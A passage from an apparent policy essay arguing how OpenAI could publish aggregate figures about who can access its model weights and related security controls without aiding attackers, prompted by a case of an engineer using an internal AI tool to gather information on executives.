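The case also bears on internal AI use. AsiaOne reports that, according to a court filing, the engineer used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such a tool can save a spy days of searching, so it should show employees only the documents they could already open. The filing suggests that investigators recovered some record of his searches, but it doesn't show whether the record came from OpenAI's logs or from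 one of his devices.

### Secrecy and disclosure

OpenAI has good security reasons to withhold details. An attacker who tests a control to learn about it may set off an alarm, but reading about it on a website carries no such risk. Details that are harmless alone can also help an attacker when combined. For example, an attacker might work out whom to target from a count of administrators, a job advertisement and a few public staff profiles. RAND's fourth security level, meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers, includes treating details of the system that protects the model weights as sensitive.

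Published figures can also distort behaviour. If OpenAI promised that fewer than 50 people could read its weights, managers might keep the number down by giving broad permissions to programs that hundreds of employees control. A sudden rise in a regularly updated figure might also reveal a large new project.

Secrecy hides a control much better from the public than from insiders, who may use AccessManager every week and know how many colleagues must approve a request. RAND also warns that when a company makes its security decisions alone, one team's unusual view of the risks can affect people far outside the company. Those people can't object to a decision if they don't know about it.

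Most of the questions have an answer that would inform the public without describing a way in:

| Subject | What OpenAI could publish | What it should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | A range for the number of people, with a separate range for those who can make full copies | Names, teams and job titles |
| Administering access | A range, and how many can change permissions alone | Their accounts and tools |
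| Executives | Whether the rules bind them, and who can grant a waiver | Details of individual waivers |
| Internal use | Whether it logs all use of unreleased models, and roughly how many people can use versions that don't refuse | What triggers a review |
| Tampering | Whether machines check signatures before loading weights | Where the signing keys are |
| Cloud companies | How many have staff who could reach decrypted weights | Sites and maintenance schedules |
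| Exceptions | The number open, the age of the oldest and the rank of the approver | The systems they affect |
| Algorithmic secrets | The share of research staff who can read the most sensitive repositories | The repositories' names and contents |

The post also leaves out the number of approvers and the length of access grants. OpenAI could publish all these figures once a year, with a delay of a few months so that they reveal little about its current projects. Collecting them should take little work if the company keeps the records its controls require. If it can't count the people who can read its weights, its security team needs that number more urgently than the public does.

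If even a range seems too risky to publish, OpenAI could publish a limit, give the exact figure to an outside auditor, and have the auditor report only whether the figure is within the limit. Readers would need to know the limit to judge whether meeting it was an achievement.
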